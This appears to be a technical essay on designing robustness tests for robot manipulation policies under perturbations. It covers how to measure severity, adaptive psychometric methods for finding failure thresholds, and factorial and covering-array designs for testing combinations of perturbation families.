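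In a lighting test, as in a camera test, a policy may succeed by relying on its wrist camera, because the lighting has very little effect on that close-up view. Fei and colleagues replaced the scene camera's images with black frames, and three policies that also had a wrist camera still succeeded in 43.6%, 43.0% and 67.3% of trials. With both cameras black, success fell to nearly zero. Saving one image from every camera, with and without the perturbation, is an easy way to see which views the perturbation affects.

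The evaluator should also run the perturbation code at zero strength, which ought to reproduce the nominal success rate. If it doesn't, something besides the perturbations differs between the nominal and perturbed runs. In LIBERO-MOR, Chen and colleagues recorded 97% nominal success for π0.5 but only 74.5% with JPEG compression at quality 90, which is barely visible. None of the 22 perturbations left the policy above 76% at its mildest setting. Such a uniform loss suggests that the runs differed in some other way, so it is safer to compare the severities with each other than with the nominal rate.

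If a perturbation makes the task impossible, even a perfect policy will look fragile. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) fixed the severities in *RoboCasa-Shift*, a benchmark of long household tasks, before running any policy under them. They inspected 156 scenes for valid starting states, intact images and the intended change, but acknowledge that this does not guarantee that a robot can finish the task. The policy GR00T N1.5 failed all 80 trials under the strongest blur, but that result alone does not show whether the policy was weak or the images were unusable.

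One policy's success shows that a task is possible. In LIBERO-MOR, π0.5 failed all 200 trials under the strongest defocus blur, but another policy, TBD-VLA, succeeded in 55.5% of them. The images evidently still held enough information, so π0.5's failure counts against it. Where every policy fails, the evaluator can use the remote-control check already suggested for combinations.

A perturbation that changes an instruction's meaning can reward the wrong behaviour. LIBERO-MOR's "ambiguous instruction" perturbation deletes descriptive words and spatial relations but keeps the original success check. Suppose there are two bowls on the table and the task is to pick up the one next to the ramekin, but the edited instruction asks only for the bowl. A policy that memorised the target's usual position will pass, while one that picks up the other bowl will fail even though it followed the instruction.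 π0.5 succeeded in 60.5% of trials at the mildest setting and 64% at the strongest, but those figures do not measure how well it copes with ambiguity.

Rewording an instruction with a language model carries a similar risk. In one of Fei and colleagues' examples, the original instruction is to push a plate to the front of the stove. The rewritten version calls the destination "the area designated for cooking heat adjustment", which could mean the knobs, and doesn't mention the front. A simple safeguard is to show the new wording and the scene to someone who hasn't seen the original, and ask what the robot should do.

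### Measuring severity in physical units

Physical units such as degrees, centimetres and milliseconds are easy to understand, and an operator can set them on a real robot. But they give no way to decide whether turning a camera by 10 degrees is as severe as halving the light. Wang and colleagues say that their three levels are ordered only within each family, and that level 2 for the camera is not equivalent to level 2 for lighting.

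Labels such as "mild" don't transfer between benchmarks either. The mildest camera setting allows turns of up to 2 degrees in RoboCasa-Shift and up to 5 degrees in LIBERO-MOR. Fei and colleagues moved the camera 15 to 75 degrees around the scene in one part of their camera family, and up to twice as far away in another.

Even a number with a unit can mislead readers if the evaluator doesn't report how the values were drawn. At its strongest level, RoboCasa-Shift turns the camera by at most 10 degrees, but it draws the position of the robot's base from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10 cm. If that distribution applies independently to each horizontal direction, the base moves more than 10 cm in about 61% of trials, so 10 cm is closer to a typical shift than to a maximum.

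### Measuring severity as a normalised distance

Sawada and Kasahara put five of LIBERO-CTRL's six families on a common numerical scale. They divide the change in each parameter, Δp_i, by a fixed unit σ_i for that parameter, and combine the results into one distance:

r = √(Σ (Δp_i/σ_i)²).

The three severities are r = 2, 4 and 8. Each has ten presets, which share a distance but divide it differently among the parameters. The units have different origins, as these examples show.

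| Family and parameter | One unit (σ) | Change at r = 8 if only this parameter changes | Basis for the unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera: angle around the scene | 3.48° | 27.9° | A physical range chosen in advance |
| Starting pose: gripper position | 2.57 cm | 20.6 cm | Spacing between LIBERO's 50 starting states for a task |
| Actuation: delay | 16 ms | 130 ms | Error in the arm's path when it replays fixed commands |

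Lighting and image quality also use physical ranges chosen in advance. In the units used for actuation, r = 2, 4 and 8 correspond to path errors of about 10, 20 and 40 mm.

The scale makes it easy to generate many perturbations of a given size, and it covers families with several parameters. But two perturbations at the same distance can be very different tests, and a policy might cope with one and not the other. For example, a camera preset at r = 8 could move the camera 27.9 degrees around the scene and change nothing else. If that distance were shared equally among the camera's five parameters, the camera would instead move 12.4 degrees around the scene, 17.1 degrees in elevation and 22.9 cm in distance, and its aim would shift by 7.0 cm and 4.8 cm.

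Equal distances also don't imply equal difficulty across families. At r = 8, the policy UniVLA succeeded in 3.8% of trials with the camera perturbed and 88.8% with the lighting perturbed. UniVLA may be especially sensitive to camera changes, or the range chosen for the camera may be harsher. We can't tell which from the shared value of r, because the units for the two families were chosen separately.

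Instructions have no natural measure of distance between them. Sawada and Kasahara use three nested categories: the first changes the vocabulary, the second also changes the local structure, and the third also changes the whole sentence frame. Chen and colleagues instead replace words with synonyms at probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.85. These probabilities measure how much of the text changes, but one unusual synonym for the target object may matter more than several synonyms for other words.

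### Measuring severity by which policies fail

Fei and colleagues define the difficulty levels of LIBERO-Plus by how many of four reference policies solve each test case. They generated 14,000 candidate cases, removed those that all or most of their baseline policies solved, and balanced the remainder to reach 10,030. They then ran the four reference policies, OpenVLA-OFT, π0, π0-fast and UniVLA. A case is at level 1 if all four succeeded, level 2 if three did, and so on to level 5, where none did.

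These levels have the same definition in every family, including language. For the four reference policies, though, the results by level are circular, because their average success in the trials that set the levels must be 100%, 75%, 50%, 25% and 0%, whatever the perturbations were. A falling curve in those trials is therefore not evidence about robustness.

A new policy's results are not fixed in this way, but the level only measures how hard the case was for four older policies. A policy with different weaknesses may do well on some level 5 cases and badly on some level 2 cases, and replacing one reference policy would move cases between levels. The levels also don't correspond to physical settings, so an operator can't set a lamp to level 4. Because the easy cases have been removed, success on the remaining ones no longer estimates success over the original physical ranges.

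Physical units are the best basis for a test plan because both the operator and the reader can use them. If site records exist, the evaluator can make families more comparable by choosing equally rare changes, such as the camera shift and the drop in brightness that are each exceeded there on one day in 20. One may still be harder for the policy than the other, but that difference is then relevant to deployment.

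Testing combinations doesn't require a common severity scale. The measured and predicted rates in ρ use the same camera setting and the same lamp setting, so the evaluator can calculate ρ without deciding whether the two settings are equally severe. A common scale matters for ranking families and for claims about what happens when "all families are at level 2".

### How the range decides which family looks worst

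π0.5's results in LIBERO-MOR show how easily a ranking can reverse. Each success rate in the table comes from 200 trials.

| Perturbation and its three settings | Mildest | Middle | Strongest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion: 10%, 20%, 40% of the image masked | 62.0% | 45.0% | 21.5% |
| Camera shift: up to 5°, 10°, 15°, with 1, 3, 5 cm | 68.5% | 46.0% | 31.5% |
| Defocus blur: width of 0.5, 1.7, 4.0 pixels | 72.5% | 27.0% | 0.0% |

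At the mildest settings, occlusion does the most damage of the three and defocus blur the least. At the middle and strongest settings, blur does the most. The 10.5-point gap between occlusion and blur at the mildest settings is a little over twice its standard error, and the gap in the opposite direction at the strongest settings is much too large to be explained by chance. An evaluator who tested only one severity could therefore identify either occlusion or blur as the policy's main weakness, depending on the severity chosen.

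The same caution applies to Fei and colleagues' conclusion that policies are most vulnerable to changes in camera viewpoint and starting pose, and relatively resilient to lighting and background changes. They describe the perturbations as modest, but moving the camera up to 75 degrees around the scene is a large change for most fixed installations. In VLA-GAUGE, two reference policies retained on average between 13.6% and 89.0% of their unperturbed performance when the robot's starting state changed, depending on the setting. A single score for "starting state" would therefore mostly reflect which settings the evaluator picked.

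A stronger setting may not be harder. In LIBERO-MOR, π0.5 succeeded in 75.5% of trials with one extra object in the scene, 82.0% with three and 93.0% with five. Three of the other six policies also improved with each increase. The number of objects is therefore a poor measure of severity here, and an average over the three settings would hide the rise in success.

A report should therefore state the range with every claim about sensitivity, for example "occlusion of 10% of the image lowered success more than blur of 0.5 pixels". It should also state the success rate at each setting, the limits and distribution of each parameter, which cameras the perturbation affected, and whether it stayed constant during a trial. Finally, it should list the candidates that failed a validity check.

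Others can fully check the test only if they have the values used in each trial. *LIBERO-RIG* comes with manifests, files that record the fixed perturbation parameters for every episode. Chen and colleagues also publish a cryptographic fingerprint that changes if anyone edits their manifest. Some of their results for π0.5 and OpenVLA-OFT have the fingerprint of an older version, which they disclose. They matched those trials to the current manifest, and a reader with the files can repeat the match.

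## Choosing the severity at which a trial tells most

A camera shift of 10 degrees may leave one policy almost unaffected and make another fail every time. In either case, the evaluator learns little after the first few trials. Trials are most informative at a severity where the policy sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails, and finding that severity requires some idea of how the policy's success rate falls as severity rises.

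### The curve of success against severity

A common model for this fall is the logistic curve,

p(x) = c / (1 + exp(b(x − θ))),

where p is the success rate at severity x. The ceiling c is the success rate the policy approaches as the perturbation vanishes, the threshold θ is the severity at which success is half the ceiling, and the slope b sets how abruptly success falls around the threshold. With a ceiling of 95%, a threshold of 10 degrees and a slope of 0.5 per degree, a policy succeeds in 88% of trials at 5 degrees, 47.5% at 10 and 7% at 15.

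The model is standard in psychophysics, the study of how perception depends on physical stimuli. Researchers there use a rising version of it to find the faintest signal a person can detect. People who must choose between two answers are right half the time by luck, so their curve starts at 50%, but a robot's curve can fall to zero because a robot rarely stands a cup upright by luck. Robots also fail more often for reasons unrelated to severity. *Comparison of methods for quick estimation of psychometric thresholds* (Chopin, Szinte and colleagues, 2026) simulated people who made such errors in 0.5% to 3.5% of trials, whereas the six policies in LIBERO-CTRL failed between 2% and 24% of nominal trials.

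A wrong ceiling shifts the estimated threshold. Chen and colleagues measured π0.5's success under defocus blur at 72.5% for 0.5 pixels and 27% for 1.7 pixels. If the ceiling is 100%, the logistic curve through these two results reaches 50% success at 1.09 pixels. If the ceiling is 76%, which π0.5 never exceeded at the mildest setting of any perturbation, the curve reaches 50% at 1.29 pixels. Both curves predict less than 1% success at 4.0 pixels, so the 200 trials there cannot distinguish them. Trials with the blur code running at zero strength could distinguish them, because the curves predict 86% and 75% success there.

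### How much one trial reveals

The Fisher information of a trial measures how well its outcome distinguishes between nearby values of a parameter. For a trial scored as success or failure, it is the squared rate at which p changes with the parameter, divided by the variance of the outcome:

I = (dp/dparameter)² / (p(1 − p)).

If the ceiling is 100%, p changes by b·p(1 − p) per unit of θ and by −(x − θ)·p(1 − p) per unit of b. Substituting these gives

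I(θ) = b²·p(1 − p) and I(b) = (x − θ)²·p(1 − p).

When the slope is known, the evaluator should therefore locate the threshold by testing where success is 50%, because p(1 − p) is largest there. This product falls from 0.25 at 50% success to 0.09 at 90% and 0.0099 at 99%, so one trial at the threshold gives about as much information as three trials at 90% success or 25 at 99%. With a slope of 0.5 per degree, 20 trials at the threshold locate it with a standard error of 0.9 degrees, compared with 2.1 degrees for 20 trials where success is 95%.

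Trials exactly at the threshold give no information about the slope, because all curves with that threshold pass through the same point, whatever their slope. The best settings for estimating the slope alone are where the success rate is 91.7% and 8.3%. An evaluator who needs both the threshold and the slope has to compromise. *Designs for Generalized Linear Models* (Atkinson and Woods, 2015) gives the design that minimises the area of the joint confidence region for the two parameters, with half the trials where the success rate is 82.4% and half where it is 17.6%.

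These percentages come from splitting the trials equally between two severities, where the log-odds of success are +η and −η. The area is smallest when η·p(1 − p) is largest, which happens when η·tanh(η/2) = 1. The solution is η = 1.543, which corresponds to success rates of 82.4% and 17.6%. For a threshold of 10 degrees and a slope of 0.5, the two severities are 6.9 and 13.1 degrees.

Sometimes the strongest safe setting still leaves success above 50%. *Support points of locally optimal designs for nonlinear models with two parameters* (2009) proves that two severities are enough in this case too, and that one of them can be the available setting nearest the threshold. But two severities can't show whether the curve is logistic, so it is worth running some trials at a third.

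When the ceiling is below 100%, the best severity for locating the threshold is one that gives a lower success rate, about 45% for a ceiling of 95% and about 35% for a ceiling of 80%. At mild severities, many failures would have happened without the perturbation, so they reveal less about its effect.

All these settings depend on the curve that the evaluator is trying to estimate. Atkinson and Woods calculate how much efficiency is lost when the threshold is known but the slope is guessed wrongly. If the true curve is four times as steep as the guess, the two severities are too far apart, nearly every outcome is predictable, and efficiency falls to 5.72%, so the evaluator needs about 17 times as many trials for the same precision. If the true curve is only a quarter as steep as the guess, efficiency is 41.52%, and the evaluator needs about 2.4 times as many. An evaluator who is unsure of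 the slope should therefore place the two severities closer together.

*Optimal one and two-stage designs for the logistic regression model* (1995) describes single-stage designs as unsatisfactory in practice because of this sensitivity. The alternative is to run a few trials, estimate the curve, and use the estimate to choose the severities for the next few.

### The psi method, trial by trial

Kontsevich and Tyler published the psi method in 1999 to estimate a person's threshold and slope together. The experimenter starts with a grid of possible curves and a probability for each. In the version that Chopin and colleagues tested, the grid has about 100 thresholds and eight slopes, all equally likely at first. Before each trial, the program does the following for every severity it could test:

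1. It calculates the chance of success at that severity, averaged over all the curves in proportion to their probabilities.
2. It uses Bayes' rule to work out what the probabilities of the curves would become after a success, and what they would become after a failure.
3. It calculates the entropy of each of these two sets of probabilities. Entropy measures uncertainty, and is zero when one curve is certain.
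4. It averages the two entropies, weighted by the chances of success and failure.

The experimenter runs a trial at the severity with the lowest average, keeps the probabilities for the outcome that occurred, and repeats the calculation. The final estimate is the average threshold under the last set of probabilities.

Suppose a policy's camera threshold is equally likely to be 6 or 12 degrees, the slope is 0.5 per degree, and the ceiling is 100%. The entropy before the trial is 1 bit.

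| Camera shift | Success if the threshold is 6° | Success if the threshold is 12° | Average entropy after one trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3° | 82% | 99% | 0.93 bits |
| 9° | 18% | 82% | 0.69 bits |
| 15° | 1% | 18% | 0.93 bits |

The method would choose 9 degrees, where the two curves differ most. A trial there removes more than four times as much uncertainty as a trial at either of the other settings.

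A later variant, psi-marginal, averages over the parameters the experimenter doesn't need before it calculates the entropy. It then tests for slope only when that helps locate the threshold. Palamedes Toolbox's *Psi or Psi-marginal adaptive method* demonstrates the same treatment of the ceiling. *QUEST+* (2017) extends the approach to any number of stimulus dimensions, parameters and outcomes, so an evaluator could also use it for trials scored on a progress scale.

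Chopin and colleagues compared six methods in simulation, with 2,000 repetitions for each threshold. The baseline, the method of constant stimuli, spreads the trials over severities fixed in advance. After 120 trials, psi-marginal's estimates were 3.6 times as precise as the baseline's. If the baseline's error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of trials, it would need about 13 times as many trials to match psi-marginal. Psi-marginal was about as precise after 60 trials as the original psi method was after 120.

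That saving is probably larger than a robot evaluator should expect. The fixed method had to cover intensities from 1 to 3,000 with nine levels, and Chopin and colleagues acknowledge that experimenters would usually concentrate the levels around the likely threshold. An evaluator who already knows that the camera threshold is between 5 and 15 degrees would save less. Estimating a slope also takes more trials than estimating a threshold. Paire, Hillairet de Boisferon and Paeye (2022), in *Empirical validation of QUEST+ in PSE and JND estimations*, used 64 trials per person for QUEST+ and 180 to 184 for the fixed method. They chose 64 based on earlier simulations, but note that other simulations had needed at least 200 trials for an accurate slope.

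Threshold methods can fail badly if success does not fall steadily with severity. When Chopin and colleagues simulated people whose performance rose and then fell again, every method that assumed a steady rise had a median error above 4,000%, compared with less than 5% for versions that allowed for the reversal. π0.5 did better with five extra objects in the scene than with one, so an evaluator should not look for a threshold in the number of objects. A few trials at widely spaced severities would reveal such a pattern before the adaptive method starts.

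On hardware, changing the severity for every trial means moving the camera every time. Atkinson and Woods' outline of sequential testing allows a few trials between updates, and running five or ten at each severity seems a reasonable compromise.

### Thresholds for several families at once

With two families, the threshold becomes a line along which the policy tolerates less dimming as the camera shift gets stronger. With six families, it is a five-dimensional surface. A grid of curves quickly grows too large to handle, since 800 curves for each of six families make about 2.6 × 10¹⁷ combinations. *Bayesian adaptive estimation of high-dimensional psychometric functions* puts the practical limit of QUEST+ at about four dimensions.

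*Look-Ahead Acquisition Functions for Bernoulli Level Set Estimation* (Letham, Guan and colleagues, 2022) replaces the grid with a Gaussian process, a surrogate model that assumes similar conditions have similar success rates. The aim is to find the level set, meaning the conditions under which the success rate is below a target such as 50%. From trials that either succeed or fail (hence "Bernoulli"), the model estimates the probability that each condition belongs to the set.

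The "straddle" rule is a simple way to choose the next trial. It favours conditions that are close to the estimated boundary and still uncertain. Letham and colleagues derived exact formulas for how a success or failure in the next trial would change the probabilities everywhere else. Their "global" methods add up these changes over 500 reference conditions spread across the whole space, while "local" methods consider only the condition being tested.

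They compared the methods on artificial problems with two, six and eight dimensions, averaging 280 runs of each. In two dimensions, all the adaptive methods classified conditions more accurately than quasi-random sampling, which spreads trials evenly without using the results. In eight dimensions, the straddle rule and both local methods did worse than quasi-random sampling, and one local method also did worse in six. Two global methods did best in both six and eight dimensions. The ranking was similar on a simulator fitted to 1,000 real responses from one person in a vision experiment.

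The weaker methods ran too many trials at the extremes. On the six-dimensional problem, one local method placed 99% of its trials within 5% of an edge of the space, versus 47% for quasi-random sampling. The model's uncertainty is highest at the edges, and single successes and failures are so noisy near the boundary that the uncertainty there hardly shrinks. In a robot test, such a method would keep choosing cells with at least one family at its weakest or strongest setting and neglect combinations of moderate changes.

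Letham and colleagues report how accuracy changes over as many as 750 trials, but not how many trials the best methods save. At one minute each, 750 trials on a real arm would take 12.5 hours. With their global methods, choosing the next trial took less than a second, so computing time is not an obstacle.

A level set shows where a policy is reliable, but not whether it handles combinations of perturbations worse than its results on single families predict, because robust and interpolating policies both have a boundary. Testing for this interaction calls for different severities.

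### Why crossed tests need milder severities

The best severity for locating a single family's threshold is usually too strong for a crossed test. On the multiplicative scale, the predicted success rate for k families together is the product of the k single-family rates divided by s00^(k − 1), where s00 is the nominal success rate. If nominal success is close to 100%, the predicted rate for six families is 0.9⁶, or 53%, when each alone leaves 90% success, and 0.6⁶, or 4.7%, when each alone leaves 60%. In 20 trials of the second combination, the evaluator should expect about one success even if the families don't interact.

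Suppose an interaction removes a quarter of the predicted successes (ρ = 0.75). The table gives the number of crossed trials needed for the gap between measured and predicted success to reach twice its standard error, treating the prediction as exact.

| Predicted success | Success if ρ = 0.75 | Crossed trials needed |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 67.5% | 18 |
| 60% | 45% | 44 |
| 40% | 30% | 84 |
| 20% | 15% | 204 |
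| 5% | 3.75% | 924 |

ρ is unlikely to stay at 0.75 at the mildest severities, which the table seems to favour. As the severity of one family approaches zero, the crossed cell becomes identical to the other family's single-family cell, and ρ approaches 1. Trials also give little information when the severities are so mild that even an interpolating policy passes (the ceiling effect), or when nearly every trial fails (the floor effect).

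The best setting between the two depends on how fast the interaction grows with severity, which the evaluator doesn't know beforehand. A predicted combined success of about 60% is a reasonable target. It leaves room for a policy to do better than predicted, and for a pair, ρ = 0.75 would lower success to 45%, well away from the floor. For a target P, each family alone should leave a success rate of

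s = s00 × (P/s00)^(1/k).

With a nominal rate of 95% and a target of 60%, the rule gives these settings:

| Families crossed | Success to aim for under each family alone | Predicted success if each family alone leaves 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 76% | 38% |
| 3 | 81% | 24% |
| 4 | 85% | 15% |
| 6 | 88% | 6% |

The fitted curve converts these rates into physical settings. The policy succeeds at rate s when the severity is x = θ + ln(c/s − 1)/b. For the policy with a camera threshold of 10 degrees, the camera should move 7.3 degrees in a test of pairs and 4.9 degrees in a test of six families. If a family never lowers success to the required rate, the evaluator can use its strongest valid setting and recalculate the prediction.

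After choosing the severities, the evaluator should measure the single-family rates again with new trials. If they chose a setting because it gave 15 successes in 20, luck may have contributed to that result, and reusing it would bias the prediction.

Crossing many families also requires more nominal trials. The prediction for six families is calculated by dividing by the fifth power of the nominal rate, which multiplies any relative error in that rate by about five. With 100 trials in the nominal cell and in each single-family cell, a prediction of 60% has a standard error of about 5 points for two families and 9 for six. Tripling the nominal trials reduces the standard error for six families to about 7 points.

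### What happens at the floor

Existing benchmark severities can be far too strong to combine. *Leap-VLA* (2026) compares eight policies on the seven perturbation families of LIBERO-Plus, with average success rates from 15.6% to 69.6%. Multiplying each policy's seven rates gives a predicted combined success of 6.7% for OpenVLA-OFT, 6.2% for Leap-VLA and less than 5% for each of the others. Correcting for OpenVLA-OFT's nominal rate of 97.1% raises its prediction only to 7.9%. Every policy with a published nominal rate near 100% would therefore score close to zero in a test that combined all seven families at these severities.

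A few families of perturbations cause most of the problem. Leaving out camera viewpoint and the robot's starting state raises OpenVLA-OFT's uncorrected prediction from 6.7% to 37%. Making these two families milder would be better than leaving them out, because the robot is likely to meet such perturbations.

PredVLA, the smallest policy in LIBERO-CTRL's main comparison, shows how results can mislead when success rates are near zero. It succeeded in 79.3% of nominal trials, but in at most 1.2% with all six families perturbed. The reworded instructions alone had left almost no successes for the combination to remove, so the share of configurations whose outcome changed between the single-family tests and the combined test never exceeded 1.25%, compared with up to 34.5% for the other policies. By that measure alone, PredVLA would look the most predictable of the six policies. Sawada and Kasahara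 warn against treating such cases as strong evidence that combined effects are absent.

Making the other five families milder would not have helped, because the predicted success for a combination cannot be much higher than the lowest single-family rate. The evaluator would have to use a milder rewording or keep the original instruction and combine only the other five families. They should still report the failure under reworded instructions, which may matter more for deployment than any interaction.

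### Policies with different thresholds

Two policies rarely have the same threshold, so a severity that suits one may put the other at its floor or ceiling. Suppose policy A has a camera threshold of 6 degrees and policy B has one of 12, both with a slope of 0.5 per degree and a ceiling of 95%. At 9 degrees, A succeeds in 17% of trials and B in 78%. If a second family lowers each policy's success by the same proportion as the camera does, the predicted success for the pair is 3% for A and 64% for B. The crossed test could reveal an interaction in B but not in A.

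With severities chosen for each policy, A would face a camera shift of 3.3 degrees and B a shift of 9.3 degrees. Each would succeed in about 76% of single-family trials and a predicted 60% of trials combining the two families. The evaluator could estimate ρ about equally well for both policies. But the comparison would no longer show that B succeeds more often at any given camera shift, and a reader might conclude that the policies are equally reliable. The evaluator would also lose the benefit of matched trials, because the policies would no longer face the same perturbation values.

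A shared severity is right for deciding which policy to deploy, because the camera at the site will slip by the same amount whichever policy is running. If A fails nearly every trial at a realistic severity, that is enough reason to prefer B. Policy-specific severities are better for finding out whether a policy interpolates, because ρ compares each policy with its own single-family results. If the budget allows only one set of severities, a setting between the two policies' preferred ones can work when their thresholds are close. At 6 degrees, A would succeed in 47.5% of single-family trials and B in 90%, and their predicted success rates with both perturbations combined would be 24% and 86%. By the calculation above, detecting a ρ of 0.75 would then take about 165 crossed trials for A and 20 for B.

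## Fixed designs for choosing which families to cross

Once each perturbation family has a chosen severity, the evaluator can treat the family as either off or on. Six families give 2⁶ = 64 combinations, or cells, and seven give 128. A fixed design is a list of some or all of these cells, drawn up before the first trial. Designs differ in how many cells they need and in which effects they let the evaluator distinguish.

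### What each design can estimate

The entries for the fractions below assume that interactions among three or more families are negligible.

| Design | Cells for six families | Cells for seven families | What it can estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 7 | 8 | Each family's separate effect |
| One at a time plus all on | 8 | 9 | Separate effects and the net effect of all interactions |
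| One at a time plus every pair | 22 | 29 | Separate effects and each pair interaction |
| Full factorial | 64 | 128 | Every effect and interaction |
| Half fraction | 32 | 64 | Separate effects and each pair interaction |
| 16-cell fraction | 16 | 16 | Separate effects, and pair interactions only in groups |
| Eight-cell fraction | 8 | 8 | Separate effects, if pair interactions are negligible too |
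| Pairwise covering array | 6 | 6 | No effects, but it can expose failures |

Six families have 57 possible interactions, from the 15 pairs up to all six together. A design such as LIBERO-CTRL, which adds a single "all on" cell, measures only their net effect, so interactions in opposite directions can cancel out.

A full factorial runs every cell and can estimate all 57 interactions. It is practical on hardware when there are few factors. Liao and colleagues ran a complete grid of three factors by hand on a real arm, leaving out only the configurations the arm could not reach. They treated the policy's randomness as negligible because the policy had behaved consistently when they repeated a configuration. Testing a less consistent policy takes many trials per cell, and running 64 cells with 20 one-minute trials each takes more than 21 hours.

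### How a fraction confuses effects

A fractional factorial saves trials by running only a chosen part of the full factorial. *Creating clear designs* describes the usual construction. The designer codes off as −1 and on as +1, starts with every combination of a few factors, and sets each extra factor by multiplying the settings of some of the others.

*Fractional Factorial Designs* (Rocke, 2025) gives an eight-cell example with four factors, in which the fourth factor's setting is the product of the other three settings. The table below applies this design to four perturbation families, with hypothetical success rates.

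| Cell | Camera | Lighting | Starting pose | Noise | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | off | off | off | off | 95% |
| 2 | on | off | off | on | 67% |
| 3 | off | on | off | on | 67% |
| 4 | on | on | off | off | 51% |
| 5 | off | off | on | on | 67% |
| 6 | on | off | on | off | 67% |
| 7 | off | on | on | off | 67% |
| 8 | on | on | on | on | 36% |

To estimate the interaction between camera and lighting, the evaluator compares the cells where those two switches match (1, 4, 5 and 8) with the cells where they differ (2, 3, 6 and 7). But starting pose and noise also match in cells 1, 4, 5 and 8 and differ in the others, so the same comparison has to serve for both interactions. Statisticians call this aliasing. The interaction between camera and pose is likewise aliased with the one between lighting and noise, and the interaction between camera and noise with the one between lighting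 and pose.

Two different policies could produce exactly the success rates in the table. One succeeds in 80% of trials under each family alone, and camera and lighting interact with ρ = 0.75. The other succeeds in 69% of trials under camera or lighting alone and 92% under pose or noise alone, and pose and noise interact with ρ = 0.75. More trials in these eight cells would not distinguish the two policies. A short test with only the camera perturbed would, because their success rates there differ by 11 points, but this fraction contains no single-family cells.

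Statisticians grade fractions by their resolution. At resolution III, some separate effects share a comparison with pair interactions. At resolution IV, no separate effect does, but some pair interactions share comparisons with each other. At resolution V or higher, pair interactions don't share comparisons with each other either. Rocke's example has resolution IV. If the evaluator tests five, six or seven families in only eight cells, the resolution falls to III, according to *Tables of 2^(k-p) Fractional Factorial Designs*. An apparent effect of lighting might then be an interaction between two other families.

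### Why six families need 32 cells

For six families, the evaluator can set the sixth switch to the product of the other five. The resulting half fraction contains the nominal cell, all 15 pairs, all 15 groups of four and the cell with all six families on. Each pair interaction is confounded only with the interaction among the other four families. If these four-family interactions are negligible, the evaluator can estimate all 15 pair interactions separately.

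A 16-cell fraction cannot estimate every pair interaction separately, because the nominal rate, six separate effects and 15 pair interactions make 22 unknowns, and 16 cells can determine at most 16. In the example in NCSS's *Fractional Factorial Designs*, part of the manual for a statistics program, the interaction of factors A and D shares a comparison with that of E and F. The design's rules imply that the 15 pairs fall into seven groups, six with two pairs and one with three (AE, BC and DF). If a group shows a large effect, the evaluator has to run more cells to find out which pair caused it.

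With seven families, a well-chosen 32-cell fraction separates only 15 of the 21 pair interactions, because the other six share comparisons. An evaluator who needs to separate all 21 has to run 64 cells or use a design outside this class.

One such design is the 22-cell plan in the table, which tests the nominal condition, each of the six families alone, and every pair. It measures all 15 interactions with ten fewer cells than the half fraction and avoids the harsh cells with four or six families on. However, each estimate uses only four of the 22 cells, while every trial in the half fraction contributes to all 15 estimates. If every measurement had the same error, the 22-cell plan would need 5.5 times as many trials as the half fraction to reach the same precision.

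For success rates, the half fraction's advantage is much smaller. Suppose the nominal rate is 95%, each family alone reduces it to 76%, and the effects multiply. Success falls to 39% with four families on and 25% with six, and these low rates give imprecise ratios. If the evaluator spreads 640 trials equally over the cells and the true ρ is 1, the standard error of the estimated ρ is about 0.15 in the half fraction and 0.21 in the 22-cell plan. The 22-cell plan needs about twice as many trials to match the half fraction's precision, but it does not assume that larger groups add nothing beyond their pairs. It may still be the better choice on hardware, where cells with many families on are also laborious to set up.

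### Whether interactions are likely to be few

Small fractions work well when few interactions matter. In *System Regularities in Design of Experiments and Their Application*, Li (2006) examined this assumption in 113 data sets from published factorial experiments, including tests of wet clutches and laser-printed paper. Li measured three regularities that experimenters commonly rely on. Sparsity means that few of the possible effects are large. Hierarchy means that separate effects tend to be larger than pair interactions, which tend to be larger than three-factor interactions. Heredity means that interactions occur mainly between factors that also have separate effects.

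The survey is good evidence that these regularities are common in engineering. However, Li used Lenth's method to decide which effects were real. The method estimates the noise from the smaller effects in each experiment, so it works best when most effects are close to zero. An experiment with many moderate interactions could therefore look sparser than it was.

Sparsity seems unlikely to carry over to learned policies. In LIBERO-Plus, all 15 pairs fell below the multiplicative prediction, by 6% to 25%, which looks more like a general tendency than a few isolated interactions. Hierarchy holds only roughly. The largest interactions did more damage than changing the background alone, which removed about 12% of OpenVLA-OFT's successes, or the lighting alone, which removed about 16%. Camera and starting pose had much larger separate effects. LIBERO-Plus tested no groups of three, so it gives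 no direct evidence on whether interactions among three or more perturbations are negligible.

Li also found that most of the clear pair interactions were synergistic. When experimenters used two factors to raise a result, the interaction usually raised it further, and when they used two factors to lower it, the interaction generally counteracted the decrease. If policies behaved this way, two perturbations together would usually do less damage than the sum of their separate effects. The LIBERO-Plus pairs show no such pattern, since eight were above the additive prediction and seven below.

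An evaluator who relies on heredity can save many trials. *RoboView-Bias* (2025), a benchmark of how visual changes affect robot manipulation, measures each visual factor alone, then analyses interactions only among those that cause significant degradation. This procedure will miss any two families that are harmless separately but damaging together.

Failures of this kind occur on individual inputs. *M3-Test* (Wan and Wang, 2026) tested models that answer questions about pictures, applying 20 changes to each image and 20 to each question, first separately and then in all 400 combinations. Qwen2.5-VL answered 540 of the 1,500 questions correctly both in their original form and under all 40 single changes, but failed 29% of those 540 under at least one combination. The figure for Qwen3-VL was 26%. Chance explains few of these failures, since about 90% recurred when rerun, while fewer than 1%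 of matched successes became failures.

These models do not control robots, and fewer than 0.6% of the combined trials on those questions failed, so the average interaction was small. The results are still a reason to include a few pairs of apparently harmless families in a robot test.

### Covering arrays can expose a failure but not measure an effect

Software testers often want to know whether any pair of settings triggers a fault. They can check this with a pairwise covering array, which needs far fewer cells than a fractional factorial. The array is a list of cells in which, for every pair of factors, each combination of settings appears at least once. For two on-off families, the combinations are both off, both on, only the first on, and only the second on.

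Serra, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Combinatorial Testing with Constraints*, give the formula for the smallest array. N cells are enough for k on-off factors when k is at most the number of ways to choose ⌈N/2⌉ items from N − 1. Five cells therefore cover up to four families, and six cells cover up to ten. Here is a six-cell array for the seven LIBERO-Plus families:

| Cell | Families switched on |
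|---|---|
| 1 | All seven |
| 2 | Camera, instruction, background |
| 3 | Camera, lighting, layout |
| 4 | Lighting, starting pose, background |
| 5 | Starting pose, sensor noise, layout |
| 6 | Sensor noise, instruction |

The array follows a construction that Serra and colleagues describe. Cell 1 has every family on, which covers "both on" for all 21 pairs. Each family is also on in two of the other five cells, and no two families are on in the same two. So for any two families, some cell has only the first on and another has only the second on. The two families are on in at most four of those five cells between them, so both are off in at least one.

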